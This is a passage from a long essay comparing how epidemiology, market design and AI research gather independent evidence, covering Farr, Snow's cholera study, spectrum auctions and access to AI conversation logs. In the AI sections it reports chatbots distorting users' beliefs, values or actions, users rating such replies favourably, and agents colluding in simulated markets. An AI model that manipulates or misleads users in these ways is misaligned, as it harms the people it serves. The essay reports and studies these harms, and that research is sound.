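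The multi-agent fund addresses Großmann's point that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. It asks for realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, and for ways to detect dangerous properties in a population of agents. The researchers who build these will learn how agents collude or cause a crash. The same simulations could help answer a separate question, whether the marketplace still supplies what people want, if the designers include simulated consumers and workers.

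Humanity AI's aim is the nearest to society-level alignment, since it wants to give communities more power over how AI is built, governed and used. Its open call was for non-profit organisations, and it particularly invited applicants who had never seen themselves as having a role in AI. A union that negotiates over software in its members' workplace may preserve more human influence than any paper on the subject. But it will not produce measures that outsiders can apply in other industries, which a field needs. Some of the remaining $490 million could pay people to study and compare such negotiations.

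The Astralis programme is also about influence, but mainly that of states over other states. A country could gain a strong position in the AI supply chain while its own citizens lost influence over their government.

The Rockefeller fellowships let young doctors leave their practices and study abroad. By contrast, the Cooperative AI Foundation has decided that its doctoral fellowships will not cover tuition or living costs in the coming year, so the $7,600 helps only students who already have other funding. That is a reasonable way to spread a small budget across an existing subject, but a student who wants to measure citizens' influence over an automated ministry must first find a department willing to fund a thesis that falls between economics, politics and computer science.

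The companies' share is high. Excluding the fellowships and Humanity AI, which mostly does not fund research as such, the programmes in the table total about $225 million, and Anthropic's pledge is nearly nine-tenths of that. Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm contribute to another $10 million. The table leaves out ordinary research council grants and the foundations that support AI safety in general, so the true share is lower. But for an economist who wants a large trial of how AI affects workers, the obvious place to apply is a company that sells AI to those workers' employers.

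Anthropic may want honest answers. Although it sells AI, it has said publicly that AI could displace many workers. The car makers' money was also useful once it went through the Health Effects Institute, which they did not control. Anthropic gave few details when it announced its fund. A design like the Institute's would require a public body to match the money, an independent board to receive it, one committee to choose the studies and another to judge them, and a promise to publish every result.

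The multi-agent fund already has some of these features. A company, a government agency and charities have pooled their money, and Schmidt Sciences manages the applications. But ARIA is not a regulator, and it has no dispute with Google that would make either of them watch the other. Three papers inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. So the funders chose questions they were already asking, though those questions may well be important.

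Krewski's team could check the Harvard study because Harvard handed over the questionnaires and death certificates. Anyone checking an AI company's findings about how its product affects work would need the company's records of how customers use it, and no law requires the company to share them for that purpose.

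## Data collected by routine and open to outsiders

Harvard's researchers spent 14 to 16 years following the people whose questionnaires Krewski's team later checked. A young field can rarely sustain a study that long. It does much better if someone already keeps suitable records for another purpose, in the same format every year, and lets outsiders use them. Critics can't easily accuse the record keeper of shaping the data to fit a theory. The records also often begin before anyone thought of the research question, so they provide the baseline that Carpenter found most places lacked.

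Epidemiologists in England and Wales owed their records to an act of 1836, and many of its supporters were thinking about religion and property.

### How the state came to count causes of death

Before the 1836 act, people who had to prove a birth or a death relied on parish registers, which recorded only christenings and burials, according to UK Parliament's history of registration. This was awkward for heirs and worse for Dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England, who had no civil register to use instead. *The Making of the Civil Registration Act of 1836* (Cullen, 1974) treats the act as both the foundation of modern vital statistics and the remedy for one of the Dissenters' major grievances. In the parliamentary debates recorded in Hansard, Lord Wynford complained that the bill's true purpose was to help the Dissenters and that nobody would admit it. He also predicted that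 the new registrars would be as inaccurate as the parish clerks had been.

The act set up a General Register Office in London and a network of local registrars. The register had a column for the cause of death, with room for about ten words. This was the column epidemiologists needed most, but the act did not require a doctor to certify the cause, so the register relied on doctors to provide it voluntarily. In 1837 the heads of three medical bodies promised to supply the information and urged every other practitioner to do the same.

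William Farr, a statistician with medical training, had to make the answers comparable. He listed nearly 200 fatal diseases in three classes: epidemic, endemic and contagious diseases; sporadic diseases, which he mostly sorted by the part of the body affected; and deaths by violence. Next to each recommended name he put its synonyms and local terms. According to an 1840 review of the *First Annual Report of the Registrar-General of Births, Deaths, and Marriages*, doctors used several names for one disease and one name for several diseases, or wrote down the final complication instead of the illness that led to it. If a child with whooping cough died of pneumonia, Farr wanted the registrar to count whooping cough. Without such a rule, two equally careful doctors could make the same epidemic look large in one town and small in the next.

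The returns for the second half of 1837 covered 148,701 deaths and had obvious faults. They listed 3,396 deaths from gastro-enteritis, 20 from peritonitis and none from enteritis, which the reviewer found hard to believe. The information from coroners' courts was worse, since it included verdicts such as "visitation of God".

Even so, Farr thought a rough count was better than an expert's impression. Thomas Sydenham, a famous seventeenth-century physician, wrote that smallpox "prevailed a little" in 1661. London's parish clerks counted 1,246 deaths from it that year. Anyone can compare that count with one from another town, which they can't do with descriptions like Sydenham's.

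A count of deaths can still mislead without a count of the population. In London, 241 of every 1,000 deaths were of people aged 20 to 50, compared with 192 in the surrounding counties. Young adults moved to London for work, and this migration, rather than a higher risk of dying there, could explain nearly all of the difference. An official count in 1821 had found 4,522 people of that age in every 10,000 in Middlesex, which included much of London, and 3,581 in three nearby counties. Their share of the population was therefore about a quarter higher, as was their share of deaths.

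The registers had other users too. Friendly societies, which insured poorer people against old age, had been relying on old, contradictory tables of life expectancy. Of 1,000 people alive at 25, 343 would reach 65 according to a table from Northampton, and 513 according to one from Carlisle. A society that budgeted with the Northampton table, but whose members lived as long as the Carlisle table predicted, would owe three pensions for every two it expected. *Mapmaking and Mapthinking* describes how doctors later used statistics and maps to study where cancer occurred. A register that insurers, lawyers and doctors all use is probably safer from budget cuts than one that serves a single group of scientists.

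### John Snow and the two water companies

John Snow, a London doctor, had argued since 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the bodies of earlier patients, often in drinking water that contained sewage. He had an unusual chance to test this in South London, where two companies supplied water from different parts of the Thames. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company drew its water at Battersea, amid the city's sewage. The Lambeth Company had moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of the tide and the sewage. Because the companies had once competed for customers, their pipes ran down the same streets, and neighbours often had different water. In *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*, Snow (1856) put the population of this mixed area at 300,000 and reported that both companies supplied rich and poor alike.

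Farr had already compared whole districts in 1853 and found that those getting some of their water from the Lambeth company suffered less than those getting all of it from the Southwark and Vauxhall company. But the total for a mixed district could not show which company's water the people who died had been drinking, so Snow needed to know which company supplied each house where somebody had died.

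When cholera returned in July 1854, the Registrar-General published details of the deaths in weekly returns, and the General Register Office later let Snow copy further addresses. He went from door to door, but many tenants did not know which company supplied their water because the landlord paid the bill. If they could not produce a receipt, Snow took a sample home and added silver nitrate, which makes salt visible as a white solid. This identified the supplier because dry weather had let seawater travel further up the Thames than usual, leaving Southwark and Vauxhall's water with nearly 40 grains of salt per gallon and Lambeth's with less than one.

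The University of East Anglia's *Snow's “Grand Experiment”* reproduces the table Snow published in 1855, which covers the first seven weeks of the epidemic, up to 26 August.

| Water supply | Deaths from cholera | Houses supplied | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall Company | 1,263 | 40,046 | 315 |
| Lambeth Company | 98 | 26,107 | 37 |
| Rest of London | 1,422 | 256,423 | 55 (Snow printed 59) |

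The rate for Southwark and Vauxhall is 1,263 divided by 40,046 and multiplied by 10,000, which is more than eight times the rate for Lambeth. The error in the last row does not affect the argument, but anyone can still find it after 170 years because Snow printed the figures behind it.

The deaths and addresses came from the state's registers, and the numbers of houses came from an existing return to Parliament. To link the two, Snow collected only the name of the water company that supplied each house where a person had died. A colleague, John Joseph Whiting, collected the names for the first four weeks in areas that Lambeth did not reach. For the next three weeks in most of those areas, Snow assumed that the supplying company's share of the deaths had stayed the same.

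Any study of this kind needs a count of harms, a count of the people exposed to the suspected cause, and a way to tell the exposed from the unexposed. If Snow had not known how many houses each company supplied, the 1,263 deaths among one company's customers against 98 among the other's might have meant only that the first had more customers. If he had not known which company supplied which house, he could only have compared districts, as Farr did. The state had already paid for both counts, so one doctor with some help could tell the exposed from the unexposed in a few weeks.

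Snow's famous table is weaker evidence than the story of streets served by both water companies suggests. By his own figures for each sub-district, 738 of the 1,263 deaths among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers were in places that Lambeth did not supply, and those places could have differed in other ways. Snow knew about this gap, but in 1854 nobody could tell him how many houses each company supplied in each sub-district.

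A government report later supplied these numbers, but Snow described faults in it in his 1856 paper. The report put some streets on the wrong side of a boundary, and its sub-district totals left out streets where nobody had died, which held about a ninth of the houses. He argued that the omission would raise both companies' death rates by about the same proportion and so barely change the comparison. During the last ten weeks of the epidemic, customers of Southwark and Vauxhall died at more than three times the rate of Lambeth's customers in every district that both companies served.

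Snow had pursued his inquiry on foot, and his early results impressed Farr so much that he had the registrars of south London take it over. From 27 August until the end of the epidemic, their official routine included asking about the water supply whenever someone died of cholera. They could not test the water or chase landlords, but they got an answer for more than three-quarters of the deaths.

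Farr and Snow used the same records of deaths but explained them differently. Farr had also found that in 1849 cholera killed fewer people in the higher parts of London, and he was inclined to think that elevation itself protected them. Snow replied that the low districts had dirtier water. He pointed to Bethlehem Hospital and two prisons, which stood on low ground but had their own deep wells and had almost escaped the disease. Because they shared the same data, each man could say exactly which fact the other had to explain.

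### Firms that must publish their own emissions

People who live near a chemical plant usually can't tell what it releases, and until the 1980s American companies seldom had to disclose it. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 required them to report it. According to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*, companies must report by 1 July each year on the previous year for each site the law covers. The resulting database, the Toxics Release Inventory, covers more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories. For each one, EPA says, companies must report how much a site recycled, burned for energy, treated or released. The public can look up any site that has reported since the programme began in 1987.

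EHS Daily Advisor's *EPA Announces 2022 Toxic Release Inventory Data* (2024) reports that total releases were 21% lower in 2022 than in 2013, and releases into the air were 26% lower. Manufacturers released 9% less while the value they added to the economy rose by 14%. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports a further decline for 2023. Embarrassment may have contributed to the decline, but the inventory can't show how much, because companies also had to obey other environmental laws and some changed what they made.

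The inventory records chemical releases, but not the harm they cause. A tonne of a weak irritant blown over a desert does less harm than a kilogram of a strong carcinogen released beside a school. To estimate harm, epidemiologists also have to work out where the chemical goes, how many people breathe it and how dangerous it is at the concentration they breathe.

For more than two decades, EPA published estimates of cancer risk with its national air pollution data. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) describes how Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit, used these estimates to study plants that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a potent carcinogen. Her 2023 maps showed that more than 14 million people lived within five miles of a site that emitted the gas, and marked 23 sterilisation plants that EPA had linked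 to elevated cancer risk. Campaigners used the maps to press for tighter limits.

EPA left the risk estimates out of its latest update but still publishes the raw pollution figures. A university team could use those figures to rebuild some of the missing estimates, but residents who want to know whether to worry about a nearby plant would first have to find such a team.

In the other case, the public never got the data. In September 2025 the health department indefinitely paused a CDC project that would have provided real-time information and expert analysis on 127 diseases that doctors or laboratories must report. The pause came after the team asked for approval to launch, according to the Silencing Science Tracker's *HHS Indefinitely Pauses CDC Infectious Disease Data Project* (2025). Jennifer Layden, who had led CDC's data office, called it one example of many difficulties, including staff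 losses.

In both cases the government could keep collecting data while outsiders lost the part that made the data easy to use. The Toxics Release Inventory is better protected because Congress required companies by law to report, and an official who dislikes the results can't exempt a company from reporting.

Market designers needed less of this protection. The Federal Communications Commission published the bids from its spectrum auctions, so economists who had no part in an auction could study how the bidders behaved.

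### Who holds the records for AI

AI's closest equivalent to these registers is the conversation logs that each company keeps on its own servers. The logs are enormous and detailed, and they build up without any researcher asking for them. They are also full of people's medical worries, business plans and quarrels, so no company could simply publish them.

Anthropic's Economic Index, last updated on 26 June 2026, summarizes how people use Claude in every US state and in hundreds of occupations, including whether they work on a task with Claude or hand it over. Like Farr's returns, the index is published repeatedly and anyone can look at it. But Anthropic chose the questions, and the index covers only the use of Claude.

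Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot in which three outside groups chose their own research questions. The groups were a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes no AI developer had publicly done this before.

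The outside researchers wrote questions such as "what task is the user working on?", and Anthropic ran the analysis, so the researchers never handled the conversations. Claude answered each question for every conversation in the sample. Software then grouped similar answers and discarded groups with too few people in them, and Claude wrote a description of each remaining group. Anthropic's staff read every description before the researchers saw it.

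The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. People set the goals in almost three out of four conversations, with Claude in a supporting role, and they mostly reworked its output. These figures are fairly reassuring about gradual disempowerment, although someone can direct work without understanding the result.

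Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how independent the work was. The company could object only over privacy, misuse, its own confidential information and factual accuracy, and the researchers were free to publish results it disliked. Anthropic altered or removed material covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each study, mostly descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading answers. Anthropic paid for the analysis and chose groups it already knew. A laboratory at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed.

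These are respectable terms, and the company has released the summary data for others to use. But the arrangement still depends on one company's permission. Errors are also hard to catch, because none of the three groups could read the conversations to check a doubtful answer from Claude, as Snow could test the water. They had to practise on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's users, who are less inclined to casual and creative chat.

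If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in every one, however small. Anthropic therefore advises them to include an answer such as "nothing notable". Farr had a related problem with doctors who recorded the wrong cause of death, but the deaths they recorded had all occurred.

The pilot's most serious gap is that it covered only conversations from free users and individual subscribers. Anthropic left out its Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who builds Claude into their own software. A study of human influence over institutions would start with those customers, because they include the companies and public offices that hand over decisions.

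### Measuring disempowerment one conversation at a time

The most direct attempt to count harm from such logs is *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

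The researchers define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for each harm. For example, a user who repeatedly asks for scripts and sends them to her partner word for word has handed over actions that should express her own values.

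A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential harm. It also checked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user who came back to say "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted.

| Finding in *Who's in Charge?* | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
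| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each |
| Signs that a user had adopted and acted on false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken actions against her own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

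Rates this low can still involve many people, since 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. But low rates are also very sensitive to rating mistakes. The model rated roughly 1,140 conversations in the sample as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false positives.

The researchers compared the model's ratings with people's and found that over 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that people had rated none, mild or moderate. The first filter also missed just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which lowers the reported rates. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that its figures for actual harm are probably a lower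 bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, though different kinds of people may have begun submitting ratings. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect this harm would miss it, and might train its models to cause more.

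The definition also limits what the study can reveal about institutions. It excludes the loss of a skill unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. It also excludes cases where someone sees her situation clearly and acts on her values but can't change the world around her. A tax official who knows that software now makes the decisions, and sincerely prefers it that way, would not count as disempowered. If every official in the country felt the same, the study's rate would be zero, but Kulveit and colleagues would still be worried.

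### A legal right to platform data

Researchers in Europe can get some company data without relying on the company's goodwill. Since October 2025, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act has let them apply to a national regulator for access to the internal data of very large platforms and search engines. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures a company takes against them. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data, or if handing them over would endanger security or trade secrets, but it can't refuse just because it dislikes the research question.

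The duty applies only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated, and chatbots are not a separate category. A chatbot that is part of a designated service, as Grok is on X, has the best chance of being covered. A standalone chatbot would have to qualify as a search engine or platform and pass the law's threshold of 45 million monthly users. In late 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature, but the duty begins only after the Commission designates a service. The AI Act lets the Commission demand information from AI developers but doesn't give outside researchers the same right.

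Even a generous reading of Article 40 would leave out a ministry that runs its own AI system or a bank that rents a model to decide on loans, because neither is a platform. The law, like Anthropic's pilot, therefore misses the use of AI inside institutions.

### What employment statistics can settle

Official statistics on jobs are far better. Governments have counted employment for decades, and most rich countries can break it down by age and occupation. Yet in 2026, economists who used such figures and company payrolls to study whether AI is reducing young people's employment reached different answers.

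*No Widespread Displacement*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford (2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

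Part of this conflict comes from counting different things. Suppose a firm of 100 people usually loses ten a year and replaces them with ten young recruits. If only five leave next year and the firm hires five young replacements, youth hiring halves while headcount stays at 100. The French findings could easily describe firms like this. Good statistics can settle such disagreements. Together, the three studies make it hard to claim either that AI had already caused mass unemployment by 2026 or that young people were finding work as easily as before.

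The cause is much harder to establish. In these studies, an occupation is usually "exposed" if researchers have judged AI capable of doing many of its tasks. Payroll records do not show whether the employer uses AI. The economists are in roughly the same position as Farr in 1853, when he could compare districts but did not know which water each house received. Youth hiring in exposed occupations might have fallen because of AI, or because those occupations include many technology jobs for which companies had overhired a few years earlier. The Canadian decline in unexposed jobs suggests another cause there, though it does not rule out a smaller additional effect from AI.

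Statistical agencies could improve on this by linking their surveys of which firms use AI to records of whom those firms employ. AI companies could help too, since they know which businesses pay them and how much AI each one uses. Even a perfect list of users would not reproduce Snow's comparison, because most of his Londoners had not chosen their water company, and many couldn't name it. A firm may buy AI because it already plans to hire fewer people.

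### The missing count

A researcher studying whether people are losing influence over a public office that awards disability benefits can count the people subject to its decisions, because the office knows how many people apply and how many decisions it makes. It is harder to find out whose cases went through the software. The office or its supplier has that information, and a law or a determined minister could make them publish it.

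Neither this office nor any other institution has a count of harms. If the records show that officials overrule the software in 2% of cases, that could mean that the software is excellent and the officials check it carefully, or that they have stopped reading the files. Few appeals could likewise mean that applicants are satisfied or that they think nobody will listen.

Employment figures aren't enough either. They show whether people still have the leverage that comes from being needed at work, but not whether an institution has stopped responding to them.

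Farr's doctors could all recognise a death, and a registrar could write down its date and address. The doctors disagreed about causes, and Farr spent years getting them to use the same words. Nobody has yet defined an event as recognisable as a death for the loss of human influence, so even a company that opened all its logs could not tell researchers how often that loss happens.

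## Clients who pay for a working design

Researchers can argue for decades about what to measure, but a client with a decision to make needs a method by a deadline and soon finds out if the method has failed. Market designers got their most famous client in August 1993, when President Clinton signed a law that let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auction radio licences. Congress gave the agency, which had never held an auction, one year to begin the first sale.

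### A regulator with a year to spare

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase proposed selling spectrum. The FCC instead held hearings to decide which applicant deserved a licence, and as licences became more valuable, the hearings and lawsuits dragged on for years. In 1982 Congress replaced the hearings with lotteries. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie report in *The Greatest Auction in History* that the chance of a windfall attracted nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. Many winners were badly placed to build a network, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform* (2020) describes how they got around the FCC's ban on selling their licences.

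Evan Kwerel, an FCC economist who had promoted auctions since the 1980s, doubts that this waste persuaded Congress to adopt them. In a 2022 Technology Policy Institute interview, *Evan Kwerel on the Origins of Spectrum Auctions*, he gave most of the credit to the budget. A 1990 law required Congress to find money for any new spending, Clinton wanted to spend, and cellular telephones had shown how much spectrum was worth. Congress exempted broadcasters, who had been the strongest opponents, from the auctions.

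Kwerel wrote the auction design part of the FCC's formal proposal and cited many economics papers. Telephone companies took this as a sign that the agency would listen to economists, so they hired the best auction theorists they could find, including Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson, Preston McAfee and Peter Cramton. When someone then asked Kwerel who the FCC's economist was, he said the matter was under negotiation, although he had not approached anyone. He called around and found that everyone was already working for a bidder. McAfee recommended his collaborator John McMillan, whom the FCC hired.

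The FCC had to invite written comments on its plans and then replies to those comments. The bidders' economists wrote filings for both rounds. They were paid to find faults in each other's proposals, which gave them a stronger motive than academic referees usually have.

### Two licences worth more together

Kwerel had proposed selling the licences one after another, with an extra bid for all of them together. McAfee and colleagues use an example to show what can go wrong. A company values two licences at $1 each on their own but at $3 as a pair, because customers could then use their phones across both areas. If it expects the second licence to cost $1, it can afford to pay $2 for the first.

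Suppose the company pays $2 for the first licence, and a determined rival then bids for the second. The first licence is worth only $1 to the company alone, but the pair is worth $3, so the company will pay up to $2 for the second. It could then have paid $4 for a pair worth $3. A cautious company would bid less for the first licence and probably lose it, even if it would have made the best use of both. Economists call this the exposure problem.

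Milgrom and Wilson, and separately McAfee, proposed selling all the licences at the same time over many rounds. The highest bid on each licence stands until somebody beats it in a later round. If the Chicago licence becomes too expensive, a company can switch to the Detroit one. In Milgrom and Wilson's version, every licence stays open until the bidding stops on all of them.

This created a new problem, because every company would rather see the others' bids before making its own, and if they all wait, the bidding stalls. Milgrom and Wilson solved it with an activity rule. Under a 50% rule, a company that hopes to win 12 licences must be active on at least six in every round, either by holding the highest bid or by making a new one. If it is active on only four, it can win no more than eight.

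The rule has to tighten as the auction goes on. Suppose ten licences are for sale and the companies want 20 between them. With a 50% requirement, they need to be active on only ten, so the bidding could stall while demand is still twice the supply. In the first auctions, the requirement started at 33%, then rose to 67% and finally to 100%.

Milgrom also argued for raising prices in large steps, because halving the step roughly doubles the length of the auction. A large step can give a licence to a bidder who doesn't value it most only if the two highest valuations are less than one step apart, and the loss is then smaller than the step. The chance of an error and the size of the loss both shrink with the step, so the expected loss depends on the square of the step and is about 1% for a step of 10%. Most of the economists were convinced, but the FCC remained wary and let the size of the step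 depend on how much competition there had been in earlier rounds.

None of this fully solves the exposure problem. That would require letting companies bid for packages of licences, which the FCC thought too complicated for a first attempt. Package bidding also has a weakness. If two small companies value one licence each at $2 and a large one bids $3 for the pair, the small companies can outbid it together, but each will hope that the other raises its bid.

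Kwerel's superior did not want the FCC to be "a beta test site". So Kwerel looked for a sale that was important enough to count as a success but small enough that the FCC could survive a failure, and settled on ten nationwide paging licences. Economists at Caltech tested designs in the laboratory, and a student there helped develop a way to run the auction by hand in case the software broke. Bidding on the paging licences opened on 25 July 1994. The FCC's first major auction of licences for mobile telephones raised $7 billion, and by 2021 its 107 auctions had raised more than $200 billion.

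Bidders soon found weaknesses in the rules. The telephone company GTE once bid $16,000,483 for a licence. The last three digits spell GTE on a telephone keypad, so rivals could tell who wanted the licence. The FCC added rules to limit such signals.

In 2000, six European governments provided a harsher test when they sold very similar licences for third-generation mobile phones. *Using and Abusing Economic Theory* (Klemperer, 2002) compares how much money each sale raised.

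| Country | Revenue in euros per inhabitant |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 650 |
| Germany | 615 |
| Italy | 240 |
| Netherlands | 170 |
| Austria | 100 |
| Switzerland | 20 |

Share prices fell during the year, but Klemperer estimates that the licences were worth between 300 and 700 euros per inhabitant in all six auctions. He blames economic theorists for some of the failures. Many had learned that open, rising bids raise more money than sealed ones when bidders hold related information. He thinks this effect might explain the difference between 640 and 650 euros, and that focusing on it distracted people from elementary questions, such as the wider context of the sale. He had advised the British government, so he was also defending a design he had worked on. Still, people knew within months which auctions had gone wrong, whereas American agencies left most of their environmental forecasts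 unchecked for decades.

### Doctors, kidneys and advertisements

Market designers have also worked for clients with no licences to sell. In the 1940s, American hospitals competed so fiercely for new doctors that some hired students almost two years before graduation, and later made offers that expired within hours. In 1952 they began using a national clearing house. Students and hospitals ranked each other, and the clearing house matched them by a procedure much like the one Gale and Shapley published ten years later.

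By the 1990s students suspected that the match favoured hospitals, and in 1995 its board hired the economist Alvin Roth to redesign it. Roth and Elliott Peranson built a version in which the applicants make the proposals. They ran it on rankings from earlier years and found that only about one applicant in 1,000 would have got a different post. They also let couples rank pairs of jobs, so that two doctors could find work in the same city. Theorists had shown that when couples take part, every possible matching may leave some people able to arrange a deal they prefer outside it. In practice the new procedure kept finding matchings without this problem, and the match adopted the procedure for 1998.

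The match's board could tell if the design was failing, because dissatisfied doctors and hospitals would start making private deals. It had less reason to ask whether the match held down pay. In 2002 a group of doctors sued, alleging that it did, and two years later Congress passed a law that protected the match from such claims.

Kidney exchange began with surgeons who had patients they couldn't help. A woman may be willing to give her husband a kidney that his body would reject. If another couple has the same problem, each donor may be able to give to the other's partner. Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver worked out how to find such swaps in a large pool, and from 2004 they helped surgeons in New England set up an exchange.

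Some lawyers worried that kidney exchanges were illegal in the United States, where it had been a crime since 1984 to transfer an organ for "valuable consideration", because a second kidney might count as payment for the first. In December 2007 Congress declared that it did not. Hospitals could then join exchanges without that worry, and by the early 2020s American surgeons were performing more than 1,000 exchange transplants a year. The designers then had to deal with their clients' incentives, since a hospital could match its easy pairs itself and send only the difficult ones to the shared pool.

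The third group of clients sells advertisements beside search results. Suppose three advertisers bid $5, $3 and $1 per click for two places. If winners pay what they bid, the first cuts its bid to just over $3, the second responds, and prices never settle. In 2002 Google began charging each winner roughly the next bid down, so the first pays $3 and the second $1. It also hired the economist Hal Varian as a consultant that year. Such companies are good clients for anyone who wants to test a theory, because they run auctions constantly and can try a change on some of them in a day.

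Clients who pay for a working design are less useful to a field that wants open results, because they can keep what they learn secret. Their interests can also differ sharply from everyone else's. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and had charged inflated prices for text advertisements. The evidence included auction settings that Google's staff could adjust to raise prices.

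### Reports that a permit requires

Environmental consultancies also depend on clients' fees, but a law created the demand for their services. An agency or developer that needed an impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act could hire a firm to prepare it. This work gave ecologists and hydrologists jobs outside universities and government.

The developer often paid for the statement, so federal rules from 1978 had the agency choose the contractor, who had to declare that it had no financial interest in the outcome. Since 2023 the Act has also let a project's sponsor prepare the statement under the agency's supervision.

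A spectrum regulator loses money and credibility if its auction fails. A developer needs an environmental impact statement that will win approval and survive in court, and it gains little if the statement's forecast about fish proves right 20 years later. The consultancy that writes the statement therefore has a paying client but gets much less of the corrective feedback that improved auctions. Companies that must buy an AI audit could easily want the same thing as the developer, a document that satisfies regulators and courts, and gain little from its accuracy.

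### Did the clients bend the design?

Most accounts of the spectrum auctions come from people who took part in them. Nik-Khah, in *A tale of two auctions* (2008), argues that these accounts are boastful and leave out a great deal. In related work from 2006, he argued that the telephone companies directed the economists' efforts, and that the FCC and its advisers changed Congress's goals into ones they could deliver. McAfee, McMillan and a co-author take the opposite view, writing that academic economists were "generally unwilling to defend their clients' goals" when these conflicted with the public interest. McAfee and McMillan were describing their own conduct, since McMillan had worked for the FCC and McAfee for a bidder.

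Their own paper contains evidence against them. MCI, a telephone company with no spectrum, wanted a single licence for the whole country, which they call one of the most obvious cases of self-interested lobbying. Various parties wanted the FCC to sell licences from largest to smallest or the reverse, or from east to west or the reverse, depending on which order suited them. Kwerel recalls that the economists held all sorts of views in the interests of their clients. He also recalls that Cramton worked for MCI, though neither account describes Cramton as arguing for the national licence.

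Nik-Khah also has a point about the goals. Congress asked for efficient use of the spectrum, which the economists generally took to mean that each licence should go to the company that valued it most. Congress also wanted licences to reach small firms, rural telephone companies, and businesses owned by women and members of minority groups. Such bidders won nothing in the first auction, where the FCC gave them a 25% discount. The FCC raised the discount to 40% in the second auction, and they won every licence that carried it. But some winners seem to have been set up to claim the discount, and after the discount they paid only slightly less than other companies did. It's unclear how much Congress achieved beyond diverse ownership on paper.

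The main evidence for the economists is that no single client got its way. Most clients at first preferred to sell the licences in sequence, but they could not agree on the order, so no sequential plan had much support. The FCC also limited how much spectrum one company could hold, which guaranteed at least three new competitors in every market. Existing operators had little reason to want that. The GW Regulatory Studies Center adds that the government gave up revenue to keep those rules.

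Laboratory results seem to have mattered too. John Ledyard of Caltech had long favoured bids on packages. In January 1994 he conceded in public that, judging by Caltech's experiments, the simultaneous auction was easier to run and would probably bring much the same benefits. Politics alone does not easily explain why he gave up his own design.

Neither side can show how well the licences were allocated, since companies keep their valuations secret. But the record suggests that capture was limited because the clients wanted different things, they argued through written filings, and the regulator's own economists could recognise a good idea. *An Insider's View of FCC Spectrum Auctions* also gives weight to the collaboration between government and academic economists. The clients still influenced which questions received expert attention. Every consultant whom McAfee and colleagues name worked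 for the FCC or a major bidder, and nobody represented future telephone customers.

The same quarrel arose again after the FCC hired a team led by Milgrom in 2012 (*FCC incentive auctions*, 2012). The team designed an auction to buy spectrum from television stations and resell it to telephone companies. In 2017 the FCC paid the stations $10.1 billion and sold most of the spectrum for $19.8 billion. ProMarket's *Was the 2017 FCC Spectrum Auction a Success or a Disappointing Failure* (2020) records an argument over whether the FCC's advisers were too close to the advisers of private-equity firms that had stations to sell. The journalist Stefano Feltri found no barrier between the two groups. Milgrom replied that the FCC's procedures enforced one and that there is a record of all the conversations.

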